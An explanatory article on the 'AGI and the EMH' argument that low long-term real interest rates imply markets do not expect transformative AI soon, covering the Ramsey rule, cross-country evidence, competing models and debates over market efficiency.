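# "AGI and the EMH": what interest rates say about when transformative AI will arrive

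## The 2023 argument: why expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates

"AGI and the EMH" uses the bond market to judge how soon investors expect very powerful artificial intelligence. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people at most mental work. EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market systematically. "AGI and the EMH" argues that if investors thought AI would soon make everyone enormously rich, or kill everyone, they would see little point in saving, and long-term interest rates would be high. Those rates were low at the start of 2023, so it concludes that either investors did not expect such AI for decades, or they were badly wrong.

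Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this case in January 2023 in *AGI and the EMH*, posted on LessWrong and the effective altruism movement's EA Forum. By November they had a first academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which lists them at Stanford, MIT and Oxford. Halperin, now an assistant professor at the University of Virginia, explained how the idea began in a Mercatus Center podcast, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Friends in San Francisco kept telling them that AI would very soon bring either untold prosperity or human extinction. Interest rates looked like a good way to test how widely investors shared that view, because both outcomes should push rates up.

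The post won one of two $50,000 first prizes in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. It wanted arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would come and how dangerous it would be, and it received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. The organiser later added, in reply to a reader, that people should not assume the winning entries had changed the judges' views very much.

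"AGI and the EMH" defines "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. To quantify this, Chow and colleagues consider two cases. "Aligned" AI does what people want and raises world economic growth above 30% a year, while "unaligned" AI causes human extinction. The argument applies only to such extreme scenarios. American growth of 5% a year would be very fast by recent standards, but Halperin conceded in the Mercatus Center interview that such a boom would be hard to detect from interest rates.

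### The rate in question

A real interest rate is the return on lending after subtracting inflation. If a bond pays 5% a year and prices rise by 3%, the lender's purchasing power grows by about 2%. For most of history, economists had to estimate real rates, because ordinary bonds pay a fixed sum of money and nobody can directly observe how much inflation lenders expect. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), which the US Treasury has issued since 1997, remove most of the guesswork. Their payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield (the yearly return a buyer locks in at today's price) is already a real rate. The yield is still an imperfect measure, because TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasury bonds and their holders want some compensation for risk.

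"AGI and the EMH" looks at bonds of ten years and longer. Over a year or two, a central bank can hold real rates above or below the level that saving and investment would otherwise produce, because wages and prices take time to adjust. Over decades, that influence fades and expected growth matters more.

At the end of 2022, the 10-year and 30-year real interest rates in the United States were both 1.6%. The 30-year rate had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero as late as March. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in autumn 2021, so buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power. Chow and colleagues considered whether new beliefs about AI might explain the two-percentage-point rise in the American 30-year rate during 2022, but they thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes.

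### Why riches and extinction both discourage saving

The link from AI to these rates is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption, or what people spend on their own living. The term ρ (rho) measures how heavily people discount the future, whether from impatience or because they may not live to see it. The term σ (sigma) measures how strongly they want to smooth consumption, or spread it evenly over time.

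Expecting faster growth should raise interest rates because an extra dollar matters less to people as they become richer. With σ = 1, the value a person puts on an extra dollar falls in proportion as their consumption rises, so if consumption rises by 30%, that value is divided by 1.3. Someone who expects that rise over the next year would need to be repaid about $130 to make lending $100 worthwhile, plus another dollar or so for impatience if ρ is 0.01. With growth of only 2%, about $103 in total would be enough. "AGI and the EMH" gives this same example, in which raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. In the data collected for the paper, real rates had never gone above 5%.

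The size of the jump depends on σ, and economists disagree considerably about its value. The range quoted in the academic version (which uses σ for the inverse quantity) implies a multiplier on growth of 0.5 to 5. Even with a multiplier of 0.5, 30% growth would mean a real rate of about 16%.

The risk of extinction raises interest rates through ρ. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be gone next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. At an interest rate of zero, this person would gain by borrowing $10, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be around to repay it, making the expected repayment $5. The advantage disappears only when the interest rate reaches 100%, because the debt then grows to $20 and the expected repayment is $10.

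Interest rates can rise without a surge in spending. If people expect transformative AI, more of them want to borrow and fewer want to lend at the old rate, so the rate has to rise until borrowing and lending match again. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin compared this to the price of apples going up when the supply shrinks. It makes little difference whether AI arrives gradually or all at once, provided that people end up much richer, or dead, before the bond pays out. This is the baseline argument, but economists have since built models in which good news about AI lowers rates, and the evidence that growth and rates move together has its own problems.

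Under this theory, a rate of 1.6% has two possible explanations. Either investors are well informed and transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors are radically underestimating AI and bonds are mispriced. In the second case, anyone who knows better could profit by betting on higher rates or by borrowing cheaply. "AGI and the EMH" leaned towards the first explanation because large mispricings seldom last. It called its argument the best available "outside view" of AI timelines, meaning a forecast that does not depend on a detailed account of the technology, but described it as one model among several that a forecaster should weigh.

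### Why not look at share prices?

In a separately published appendix, Chow and colleagues argue that the share prices of chipmakers and technology companies are no use for finding out what investors think about AI. Their main reason is that share prices can only reflect expectations of good outcomes. If investors came to expect extinction, AI companies would be worth nothing, like everything else, so a high share price might mean that investors are confident AI will be aligned or that they aren't thinking about AI at all. Even if things go well, shareholders may never receive the profits. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and a government might nationalise a company that held such a technology. It is also hard to know which shares to watch, because the first company to develop transformative AI might not be publicly traded.

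The last reason in "AGI and the EMH" is that faster growth has two opposite effects on a share's price. It raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. In a textbook formula, if dividends grow at the same rate g as the economy, a share is worth its dividend divided by r − g. Substituting the Ramsey rule for r makes the divisor ρ + (σ − 1)g. At σ = 1, the value the paper uses, growth drops out, so investors who expect 30% growth would pay the same multiple of today's dividend as investors who expect 2%. If σ is above 1, the investors who expect faster growth would pay less.

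Matthew Barnett, one of the people whose use of share prices the appendix criticises, replied in the comments that the conclusion was overstated. He had proposed watching the share prices of semiconductor companies relative to other shares, since most big chipmakers are public and hard to displace. Nvidia had risen by about 161% since he suggested this less than a year earlier. Using relative prices avoids the discounting problem, at least roughly, because a higher interest rate weighs on all shares. It doesn't solve the problem of extinction, which would wipe out all companies. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also prefer bonds, but for a different reason. A safe bond's payments are fixed in advance, so a change in its price must come from a change in how investors value future money, whereas a share's price may also change because investors expect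 different payments.

### From a forecast to an interest rate

The jump from 3% to 31% assumes certainty about growth, which nobody has. Uncertainty makes the rise much smaller. Suppose investors see an even chance that 30% growth starts tomorrow and lasts for thirty years, and an even chance that growth stays at 1.8%. The thirty-year interest rate should then be close to 5%, far below the 17% or so that the Ramsey rule gives for the average growth rate of about 16%. A bond that pays out in thirty years is nearly worthless to people in the rich future, so almost all of its value comes from the chance of ordinary growth. Its price therefore falls by about half, which adds little more than two percentage points a year to the interest rate over thirty years.

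To handle this, Chow and colleagues use the Euler equation, the more general formula from which the Ramsey rule comes. For a bond that pays one unit of purchasing power after T years, with σ = 1, it amounts to

price = β^T × average of (consumption now ÷ consumption in year T), counting extinction as zero

where β is a discount factor just below one, for impatience. The yield is the yearly return that this price implies.

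"AGI and the EMH" bases its AI timeline on the work of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who estimated how much computation the human brain performs and projected when computers would match it. Her 2022 update put the median date for transformative AI at 2040. Smoothed out, her forecast becomes a 2% chance each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. The paper assumes a 15% chance that the AI is unaligned, which was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. It also assumes that growth is 1.8% until aligned AI arrives and 30% afterward.

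With no prospect of transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8% at every horizon. With Cotra's timeline, the 30-year rate rises to 5.9%. A promise of $100 (in today's purchasing power) thirty years from now would cost about $43 at the first rate and $18 at the second. At the actual rate of 1.6%, it cost about $62.

Those last figures expose a weakness, since the model's rate is much too high even without AI. "AGI and the EMH" acknowledges this. Simple models of this type are known to overstate rates, and adding precautionary saving, the extra saving people do because the future is uncertain, would lower them. The paper focuses on the three-point difference instead of the level. It also tests a version with a 20% chance that the economy stops growing for good by 2053, which gives people a reason to save, and Cotra's timeline still raises the rate by 2.1 points.

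### Checking the result by hand

The difference can be reproduced on a pocket calculator, using a shortcut that is worked out here and is not in the post. Think of the $100 promise again. If transformative AI has not arrived by year thirty, the payment is worth what it would have been worth anyway. If humanity is extinct, it is worth nothing. If aligned AI arrived some time ago, it is worth very little: ten years of 30% growth leave people more than eleven times as rich as they would otherwise have been, and at σ = 1 they value the $100 at less than a tenth as much. So, to a first approximation, the price falls in proportion to the chance that no transformative AI arrives before the bond pays, and

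added yield ≈ −ln(probability of no transformative AI within T years) ÷ T

Cotra's inputs put the annual chance of transformative AI at 2% for seven years, 3% for seven and 4% for sixteen. The chance of thirty years without transformative AI is then 0.98^7 × 0.97^7 × 0.96^16, or about 0.365. The negative natural logarithm of that is 1.008, and dividing by thirty gives about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 in "AGI and the EMH".

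The shortcut gives a slightly high yield because it treats every future with aligned AI as worthless to the bondholder, even when AI arrives just before the bond pays. After only three years of fast growth, people are about twice as rich as they would have been, and the $100 keeps about half its value. A year-by-year calculation with the Euler equation, with β at 0.99 and fast growth starting in the year AI arrives, shows that these late arrivals add 0.064 to the factor on the bond's price if AI is certain to be aligned. The factor is then 0.429 instead of 0.365, and the yield is 5.8%. If AI is certain to be unaligned, the late arrivals add nothing and the yield is 6.3%. With the 15% chance of misalignment, it is 5.9%. "AGI and the EMH" reports the same three rates.

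This explains what may be the oddest result in the post: going from no risk of extinction to certain extinction when AI arrives moves the 30-year rate by only half a percentage point. For a bondholder, extinction and safe AI are nearly the same, because the bond stops mattering after either one, though more abruptly in one case than the other. Andrews and Farboodi reach the same conclusion in a more general model, where extinction and limitless abundance have identical effects on bond prices. People who disagree completely about whether AI will be safe can therefore still use interest rates to judge when it will arrive, but they could learn almost nothing from high rates about which outcome investors expect.

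Timing does move the rate. "AGI and the EMH" runs the model with several other forecasts, three of which (10%, 20% and 45% by 2043) correspond to thresholds and a median that the FTX Future Fund had published.

| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate, authors' model | Same, by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.1 | 3.4 |
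| 50% within ten years | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 50% within five years | 13.0 | 13.9 |

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI as early as Cotra's timeline, and that they were "decisively rejecting" its arrival within ten years. The second claim is much safer than the first. Without AI, the model gives a rate 1.2 points above the observed one, and by the shortcut, that error is as large as the effect of a 30% chance of transformative AI within thirty years. A 10% or 20% chance by 2043 would have a smaller effect than that, so somebody who holds that view need not be much troubled by a 1.6% rate. But anyone who gives it an even chance within five years has to explain why the rate is thirteen points too low.

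## Does expecting transformative AI really raise interest rates?

The Ramsey rule is a claim about how people save. Economists have tested it many times outside the context of AI, and it has not done well. Andrews and Farboodi list five studies, published between 2013 and 2024, that found either a modest or a negative link between growth and real interest rates. If ordinary growth doesn't raise rates, it is harder to believe that explosive growth would, so Chow and colleagues collected their own evidence.

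### Growth and interest rates in the data

Chow and colleagues first plotted the yield on inflation-linked government bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, on the last trading day of each year, against each country's economic growth over the following ten, fifteen or twenty years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. On the fitted line for ten-year bonds, a yield one percentage point higher went with growth about one point higher. If this line is taken "far too seriously", in their words, the yields at the end of 2022 would predict growth over the next decade of 2.6% a year in America and 0.7% in Britain.

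The plots contain much less information than the number of dots suggests. The American data begin in 1999, so by 2022 only four twenty-year growth periods, counted from year-end to year-end, were complete, and all four share the same seventeen years. Growth in the four countries also moves together. Over the same period, populations aged, retirements lengthened and capital began to move more freely between countries, all of which may have affected interest rates. Chow and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but reply that transformative AI would be such a large shock that its effect should outweigh everything else.

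Chow and colleagues' better test uses expected growth, which is what the theory is about. It draws on ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries from Consensus Economics, a firm that polls professional forecasters. They measured real interest rates in two ways: from inflation-linked bonds, where they exist, and by subtracting forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. They also subtracted an estimate of default risk. They then estimated how much the real rate changed when forecasters revised expected growth by one percentage point.

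| Period of change | Inflation-linked bonds: consumption growth | Inflation-linked bonds: GDP growth | Ordinary bonds: consumption growth | Ordinary bonds: GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between consecutive surveys | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All twelve estimates are positive, and eleven are statistically significant at the 5% level. They average 0.53, so each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real interest rate about half a point higher. But growth forecasts explain at most a tenth of the variation in interest rates in any of the twelve regressions.

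An effect of 0.53 is about half as large as the one in the baseline model, which sets σ, the desire to smooth consumption, at 1. In the year-by-year calculation with Cotra's timeline, lowering σ to 0.53 reduces the AI-driven rise in the 30-year real rate only from 3.1 points to about 2.5. The reduction is small because a bond's payment is worth little after a decade of 30% growth under either value of σ. The lower σ also brings the model's rate without AI down from 2.8% to 2.0%, closer to the 1.6% that the bonds actually paid.

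A more serious problem is how far the result has to be extrapolated. To remove outliers, Chow and colleagues dropped every case in which forecasters changed their growth forecast by more than half a percentage point between surveys. Aligned AI, by their definition, would raise growth by about 28 percentage points. The data support the direction of the effect over a tiny part of that range, and support for the rest comes only from theory.

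It is also unclear whether the growth forecasts caused the changes in rates. A recovery from a financial crisis, for example, could raise both. The 2023 paper proposed using patents to settle this, since news of an important invention should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to the bond market, but the section on patents contained only the words "In progress". Chow and colleagues revised the paper in December 2024 as *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, and wrote in the abstract that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term rates, citing the cross-country data. Andrews and Farboodi, who cite a version from June 2026, describe the finding more cautiously as a positive correlation.

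Chow and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for why earlier studies found so little. Some used short-term rates, which central banks raise to slow the economy, so high rates and low growth go together. Many also estimated expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, American inflation was 3.7% but falling fast, and professional forecasters expected 2.7% over the next year. A researcher who assumed past inflation would continue would have put the real interest rate a percentage point too low. Older bonds pose another problem, because lenders demanded extra interest from governments that might not repay, as they probably did during the Napoleonic wars.

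Their results fit this explanation. When they compare the levels of rates and expected growth instead of changes in them, the estimated effect is 0.60 to 0.65 with inflation-linked bonds but only 0.19 with ordinary bonds, for which inflation and default risk are harder to measure. But the ordinary bonds also come from many more emerging economies, so poor measurement may not fully explain the gap.

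### Do people save less when they expect to die?

Nobody has data on how investors behave before human extinction. The closest evidence comes from people who learned something about their own life expectancy, and Chow and colleagues review several such studies. When a new AIDS treatment became available in Malawi, people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people who had been too pessimistic about their survival invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them their actual chances. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

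These findings support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. But an education pays off only through years of work, whereas a government bond can be sold or left to one's children. Extinction would leave no children to inherit, so it might discourage saving more strongly than an individual's illness does. And as Chow and colleagues acknowledge, a change in one person's saving need not affect the interest rate for the whole economy.

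Evidence about threats to everyone is weaker still. "AGI and the EMH" reports that in a 1990 survey of 431 Americans, people who thought nuclear war more likely saved more, the opposite of what the theory predicts. It also reports that a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s found lower saving where fear of nuclear war was greater. Neither result is strong evidence about extinction, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and people might save in case they were among them.

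The chance of surviving a catastrophe in poverty can cancel the effect of extinction risk on bond prices. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe before a bond pays out, and people otherwise expect the same consumption as today. If every catastrophe means extinction, the bond loses 10% of its value. But suppose one catastrophe in five leaves people alive with a fifth of today's consumption. At σ = 1, those survivors would value each dollar five times as much, and the bond would lose nothing, because 0.90 + (0.02 × 5) = 1. If more than one catastrophe in five ended this way, fear of AI would lower interest rates. This assumes the government would still pay its bonds after the collapse, which is doubtful in a ruined economy.

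### Uncertainty about growth

Precautionary saving can lower interest rates even without a catastrophe. Chow and colleagues include it in a longer version of the Ramsey rule, which in the notation used here is

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V

where V is the variance of consumption growth, a measure of how uncertain it is. Expecting AI could therefore raise g and still lower the interest rate, if it raised V by enough.

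At σ = 1, cancelling the effect of a rise in growth from 2% to 30% on the interest rate of a one-year loan would require a standard deviation of about 75 percentage points in next year's growth. For a thirty-year bond, a standard deviation of 14 points in the average growth rate would be enough, because differences in growth compound. But the thirty-year result depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where consumption shrinks for decades and a safe payment becomes extremely valuable.

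If AI can only add to growth, uncertainty about how much it adds can't push the interest rate below what it would have been without AI. But an investor who thinks AI might bring either great wealth or a long depression could reasonably accept a lower rate.

### What if there are new things to buy?

Nicholas Decker raised a different objection, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in January 2025 under the title *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* Growth can mean more of the same goods, but also better goods or new ones. Televisions, for example, have become cheaper and much better. If AI makes future goods good enough, a dollar might buy more happiness later than it does today, even for someone who is much richer by then. People would then want to save more, and interest rates would fall.

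The academic paper discusses a milder version, based on work by the economist Philip Trammell, in which new goods stop the value of an extra dollar from falling as people get richer. Aligned AI would then have no effect on interest rates. The same would be true if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's, since growth that raised everyone's consumption equally would leave them no more satisfied. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases, because people can't benefit from new goods or status after they die.

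A commenter on the EA Forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* replied that new goods have historically slowed the decline in the value of an extra dollar without reversing it. The commenter expected most investors to assume this would continue, in which case low rates would still be some evidence against AGI arriving soon. The exception discussed was a longer life, since someone who expected to be able to buy another century of life might save a great deal for it, depending on the price.

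This reply seems right for moderate growth, but it again relies on history. An economy growing at 30% a year would produce new goods much faster than any economy has, and nobody knows how much people would want them.

### Who gets the gains?

The baseline model has a single representative household, which receives the average share of everything. Adding unequal or risky incomes does not necessarily change the argument. In one standard model that Chow and colleagues discuss, people's individual risks make them save more, which lowers the interest rate at all times, but an extra percentage point of growth still raises the rate by as much as it would without those risks. The results change more when AI alters who owns what. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models of this, with opposite results.

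Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, describes a race to own AI. Households don't know when transformative AI will arrive, but they share a forecast based on either Cotra's estimates or those of Metaculus, a forecasting website. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human work. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the income from it now goes to the households that control the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns at that moment:

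household's AI labour = (its capital)^λ ÷ average of (capital)^λ across households

The parameter λ (lambda) sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. At λ = 0, every household gets an equal share, and the model matches Chow and colleagues' model without extinction. At λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. At λ = 2, a household with twice as much capital gets four times as much AI labour.

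With λ = 1, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race. They rise even though households in the model save more, which normally lowers interest rates. This is because capital now provides a claim on future AI labour as well as its ordinary return. A bond provides no such claim, so a borrower has to offer a much higher interest rate to persuade anyone to hold one. Meanwhile, the extra saving drives down the ordinary return on capital. Since every household is trying to get ahead of the others, none ends up with a larger share of that labour, and they all give up consumption without gaining an advantage.

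The high interest rate therefore depends on bonds not counting in the race for AI labour. If an owner of $1 million in Treasury bonds could claim as much AI labour as an owner of $1 million in shares, the gap between the two returns would disappear, and the race would push interest rates down as capital accumulated. Maresca leaves open whether markets or politics would allocate AI labour. A political settlement that favoured the rich might count bonds and shares equally.

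Maresca's second paper, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), has a very different result, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at all maturities, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly.

The reversal happens because the people who gain from AI are not the people who set the price of bonds. As Andrews and Farboodi explain the model, AI shifts wealth towards households that invest in risky assets. Other households hold safe bonds, so they miss out on the capital gains, and their work may be worth less. Suppose one of them expects to consume 20% less next year. At σ = 1, a dollar will then be worth 25% more to them than it is now, so they would lend $100 even if they got back only about $81. Bond prices would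 reflect these households' expectation of becoming poorer, even though average growth could be very fast.

Normally, the two groups would trade. The future winners would borrow against their gains to spend now, pushing interest rates up, and the future losers would buy shares in AI companies. The model works only if something prevents enough of this trade, a condition economists call incomplete markets. Displaced workers would have an especially good reason to own AI shares, which would pay off just when their wages fell. With an equity premium above 20%, they would also give up a huge return by staying in bonds. The economist Scott Sumner, on his blog *The Pursuit of Happiness*, does not find the assumptions about income distribution in models of this kind plausible. Still, many people own few or no shares today, and rates could rise by less than the baseline model predicts even if only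 some of them changed their behaviour.

In Ricardo Caballero's model of an AI boom, also from 2026, interest rates fall without anyone becoming poorer. Rich households save a larger share of their wealth than others do. If AI raises share prices and most of the gains go to the rich, total saving increases and interest rates fall. Low rates then help support high share prices and further investment in AI. Andrews and Farboodi consider this a more optimistic explanation than Maresca's because it allows for rising consumption for most people.

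The question of who benefits also comes up in a disagreement at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) quotes Michael Barr, a Fed governor, who expects AI to raise the long-run real interest rate. He argues that businesses will want to borrow to invest and that households will save less because they expect higher wages. The second reason does not apply in Maresca's 2026 model.

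Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, argue instead that AI will lower production costs and inflation, so the Fed can keep real rates lower without overheating the economy. Their argument holds as long as spending doesn't grow faster than the economy's capacity. But if people expect to be much richer, consumption smoothing implies they will try to spend some of that future income before the extra capacity exists.

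### Safer government debt

All of these models treat government bonds as safe. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron (2026) argue that AI could lower Treasury yields by making the bonds safer. Faster growth would bring in more tax revenue, so investors would demand less compensation for the risk of lending to the government. Yields could then fall even if people's desire to save stayed the same.

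Andrews and Farboodi found that Treasury yields tended to fall around the release of new AI models. One possible explanation is that investors came to see American debt as safer. If so, the price of credit default swaps, which insure bondholders against default, should have fallen too, but it showed no strong pattern. This counts against the explanation, although the swaps covered only five years and worries about government debt may concern a more distant future.

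### The conditions that matter

Expecting transformative AI raises the yield on a government bond only if the investors who set its price expect an extra dollar to be worth less to them, on average, when the bond pays than it is today. Any improvement in the government's finances must also be too small to cancel this effect. GDP growth guarantees neither condition. To meet the first, it must reach the people who buy bonds and leave them with fewer unmet wants.

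The argument from extinction depends less on such details, because extinction would make money worthless to rich and poor alike. But it has the weakest evidence, and it requires investors to put little weight on surviving a collapse. The interest-rate argument is therefore strongest against someone who expects AI either to make nearly everyone rich within a few years or to kill everyone. Someone who expects 11% growth, with most of the gains going to shareholders and many workers losing their jobs, has much less reason to doubt that forecast because of a real interest rate of 1.6%.

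## Do bond prices contain a forecast about AI?

Even if expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates, a low rate is evidence about AI only if the people who trade bonds know something about AI and act on it. Chow and colleagues rely on the efficient market hypothesis for this assumption. They think that any price is "almost certainly wrong" but that nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low, because anyone who could would keep trading until the price moved.

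### The money at stake

Chow and colleagues estimate how much traders could gain if the bond market is wrong about AI. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US Treasury bonds, with an average duration of four years, so a one-point rise in yields would reduce the bonds' value by about 4%. A three-point rise, the effect of Cotra's timeline, would reduce it by 12%, or about $2 trillion. Bonds with over ten years left to run account for slightly more than half of that loss, or about $1 trillion. No single trader could collect all of it, but even a tiny share would be a large profit.

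"AGI and the EMH" also gives two examples of share prices apparently revealing facts that nobody had published. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seem to have worked out which company was responsible before any definitive information came out. After the American hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that lithium producers' shares had risen by 461%, while shares in producers of other metals the bomb might have contained were flat. He concluded that the bomb contained lithium and circulated a paper about it at RAND, the research institute where he worked. RAND's leaders, who apparently knew he was right, suppressed the paper.

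In both cases, though, the answer already existed and some people probably knew it, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. A market could be very good at revealing what a few people already know and still be poor at forecasting the next thirty years. Chow and colleagues list tests of long-range market forecasts among the research they would like to see.

Such tests face the joint hypothesis problem, which Eugene Fama described in 1970. Nobody can judge whether a price is right without a model of what it should be, so when the price and the model differ, either could be wrong. Suppose investors see a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. In the baseline model, this adds 1.1 percentage points to the 30-year real rate, whereas in Maresca's 2026 model AI slightly lowers yields. A real rate of 1.6% could therefore mean that investors are ignoring AI, or that they have thought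 about it carefully and expect other people to get the gains. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say the useful question is how quickly information reaches prices, which they think is usually "pretty fast".

### Does anyone in the bond market think about AI?

One commenter on the EA Forum argued that bond prices can't aggregate traders' forecasts of transformative AI because traders haven't made any. Share prices reflect companies' prospects because analysts closely study products, customers and managers. The commenter claimed that trading firms' internal messages would contain nothing about how AI timelines affect interest rates, and that any trader who had thought about it would control too little money to affect prices.

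In a comment summarising their replies to critics, Chow and colleagues said the objection would rule out ever betting that an asset is mispriced, since anyone who makes such a bet believes they have noticed something others missed. They also pointed to investors who were clearly thinking about AI. The fund manager Cathie Wood expected AGI within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise economic growth to 30–50% a year. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047.

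But Wood and Son are known for buying technology companies, and their views may not affect bond prices. Another commenter made a similar point about Jane Street, a trading firm where many employees reportedly read LessWrong. Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off, so an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere. A third commenter thought that a fair number of investors might have a view on whether transformative AI will arrive within five or ten years, but that almost none had a view on what will happen thirty years from now. If so, low rates are better evidence against very short timelines than against transformative AI arriving in the 2040s.

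Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that most wealthy and influential people doubted that AGI was near. If a few believers bet on it, he said, hedge fund managers, bankers and billionaires with more money would take the other side. Halperin replied that market prices "are not a democracy" (*All of basil.halperin's Comments + Replies*, EA Forum). He argued that the best-informed traders have the most to gain from trading, so their trades determine the price.

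Who is right depends on how other investors react. If they realise a buyer knows more than they do, they will refuse to sell at the old price, and the price can move with hardly any trading. If they think the buyer is mistaken, they will sell at that price. Suppose investors with 5% of the money think transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date, and everyone else says 1%. In a simple betting market where everyone has σ = 1, the odds would imply a chance of about 3.5%, so the believers could be right without having much effect on the price.

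Normally, traders who are right make money and attract imitators, which gives them more influence. A commenter who was investing in AI shares warned that this can take a long time. After the 2020 American election, partisans betting that Donald Trump would overturn the result outweighed better-informed bettors for a while. Halperin replied that government bond markets are far larger than sites like PredictIt, which limited the size of bets. The commenter answered that the same mispricing appeared on cryptocurrency markets without such limits. Correcting a price could take even longer with AI, because someone with a good forecast for 2040 may not profit from it until shortly before then.

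### A bet that pays when money is worthless

Jakob's EA Forum post *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (2023) argues that even an investor with plenty of money might have no reason to correct the price. Jakob imagines a machine that pays out $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. By then, its owner will be dead, or so rich that $100 makes no difference. The payout is therefore worthless, so nobody should pay for the machine the day before or, by the same reasoning, on any earlier day. If interest rates rise only when transformative AI is about to arrive, a bet on higher rates is useless for the same reason.

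Rates could rise earlier, leaving investors time to enjoy the profits. But Jakob thinks this would require ordinary savers to expect transformative AI and save less. A rich investor can spend more, but Jakob estimates that tens of millions of people would have to do so before interest rates moved. Interest rates would then be more like "a poll of upper middle class consumers" than a forecast by well-informed investors.

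Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledged that AI might kill everyone overnight, before the market could correct. They also suggested a strategy that works even if the market never corrects, which is to borrow at today's low rates and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research. This gives people who expect transformative AI soon a reason to borrow, but there may still be too few of them to affect a market this large.

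The objection is also weaker if AI might leave property and financial markets intact, because the winnings would still be worth having. Jakob later added that this outcome was more realistic. One reader replied that many investors who expected transformative AI soon were already betting on it by buying AI shares, because the returns were better. Some also liked cheap 30-year mortgages, which are a small bet on higher rates.

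Betting on rates has practical problems too. "AGI and the EMH" mentions funds that use borrowed money to multiply the gains from falling bond prices. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that these funds reset their borrowing every day, so their return depends on the path rates take. An investor could be certain where rates would end up and still face large losses on the way.

### Were markets slow on Covid?

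Several commenters cited the start of the Covid pandemic as evidence that markets miss unusual risks. American share prices levelled off in early January 2020 and didn't start to crash until 20 February. A commenter who had written about the virus for Vox thought that people they knew had done much better than markets. They recalled a warning on the EA Forum on 26 January and a discussion at home on 6 February about what to stock up on.

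Others thought investors had been reasonable. One commenter, who had taken part in a mid-January forecasting tournament, said that only one entrant had thought the virus more likely than not to kill 10,000 people. Another had criticised the market's delay, but changed their mind after finding a timeline of cases. It showed that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases. The crash also came about three weeks before most of the public grasped the danger.

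The joint hypothesis problem arises here too, because nobody agreed on what the right price was. Someone who bought American shares just before the crash was still up 20% in January 2023. At worst, investors seem to have reacted a few weeks late, which would hardly matter for a forecast about the next thirty years. But a pandemic was a familiar risk and anyone could follow the case counts, whereas investors may not get such a clear warning about AI.

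### How yields move when new AI models come out

Arguments like these can't settle whether bond investors pay attention to AI, so Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields moved when new models came out. Their July 2026 paper covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. On average, long-term Treasury yields fell around these dates, by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. For example, METR, which tests AI models, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

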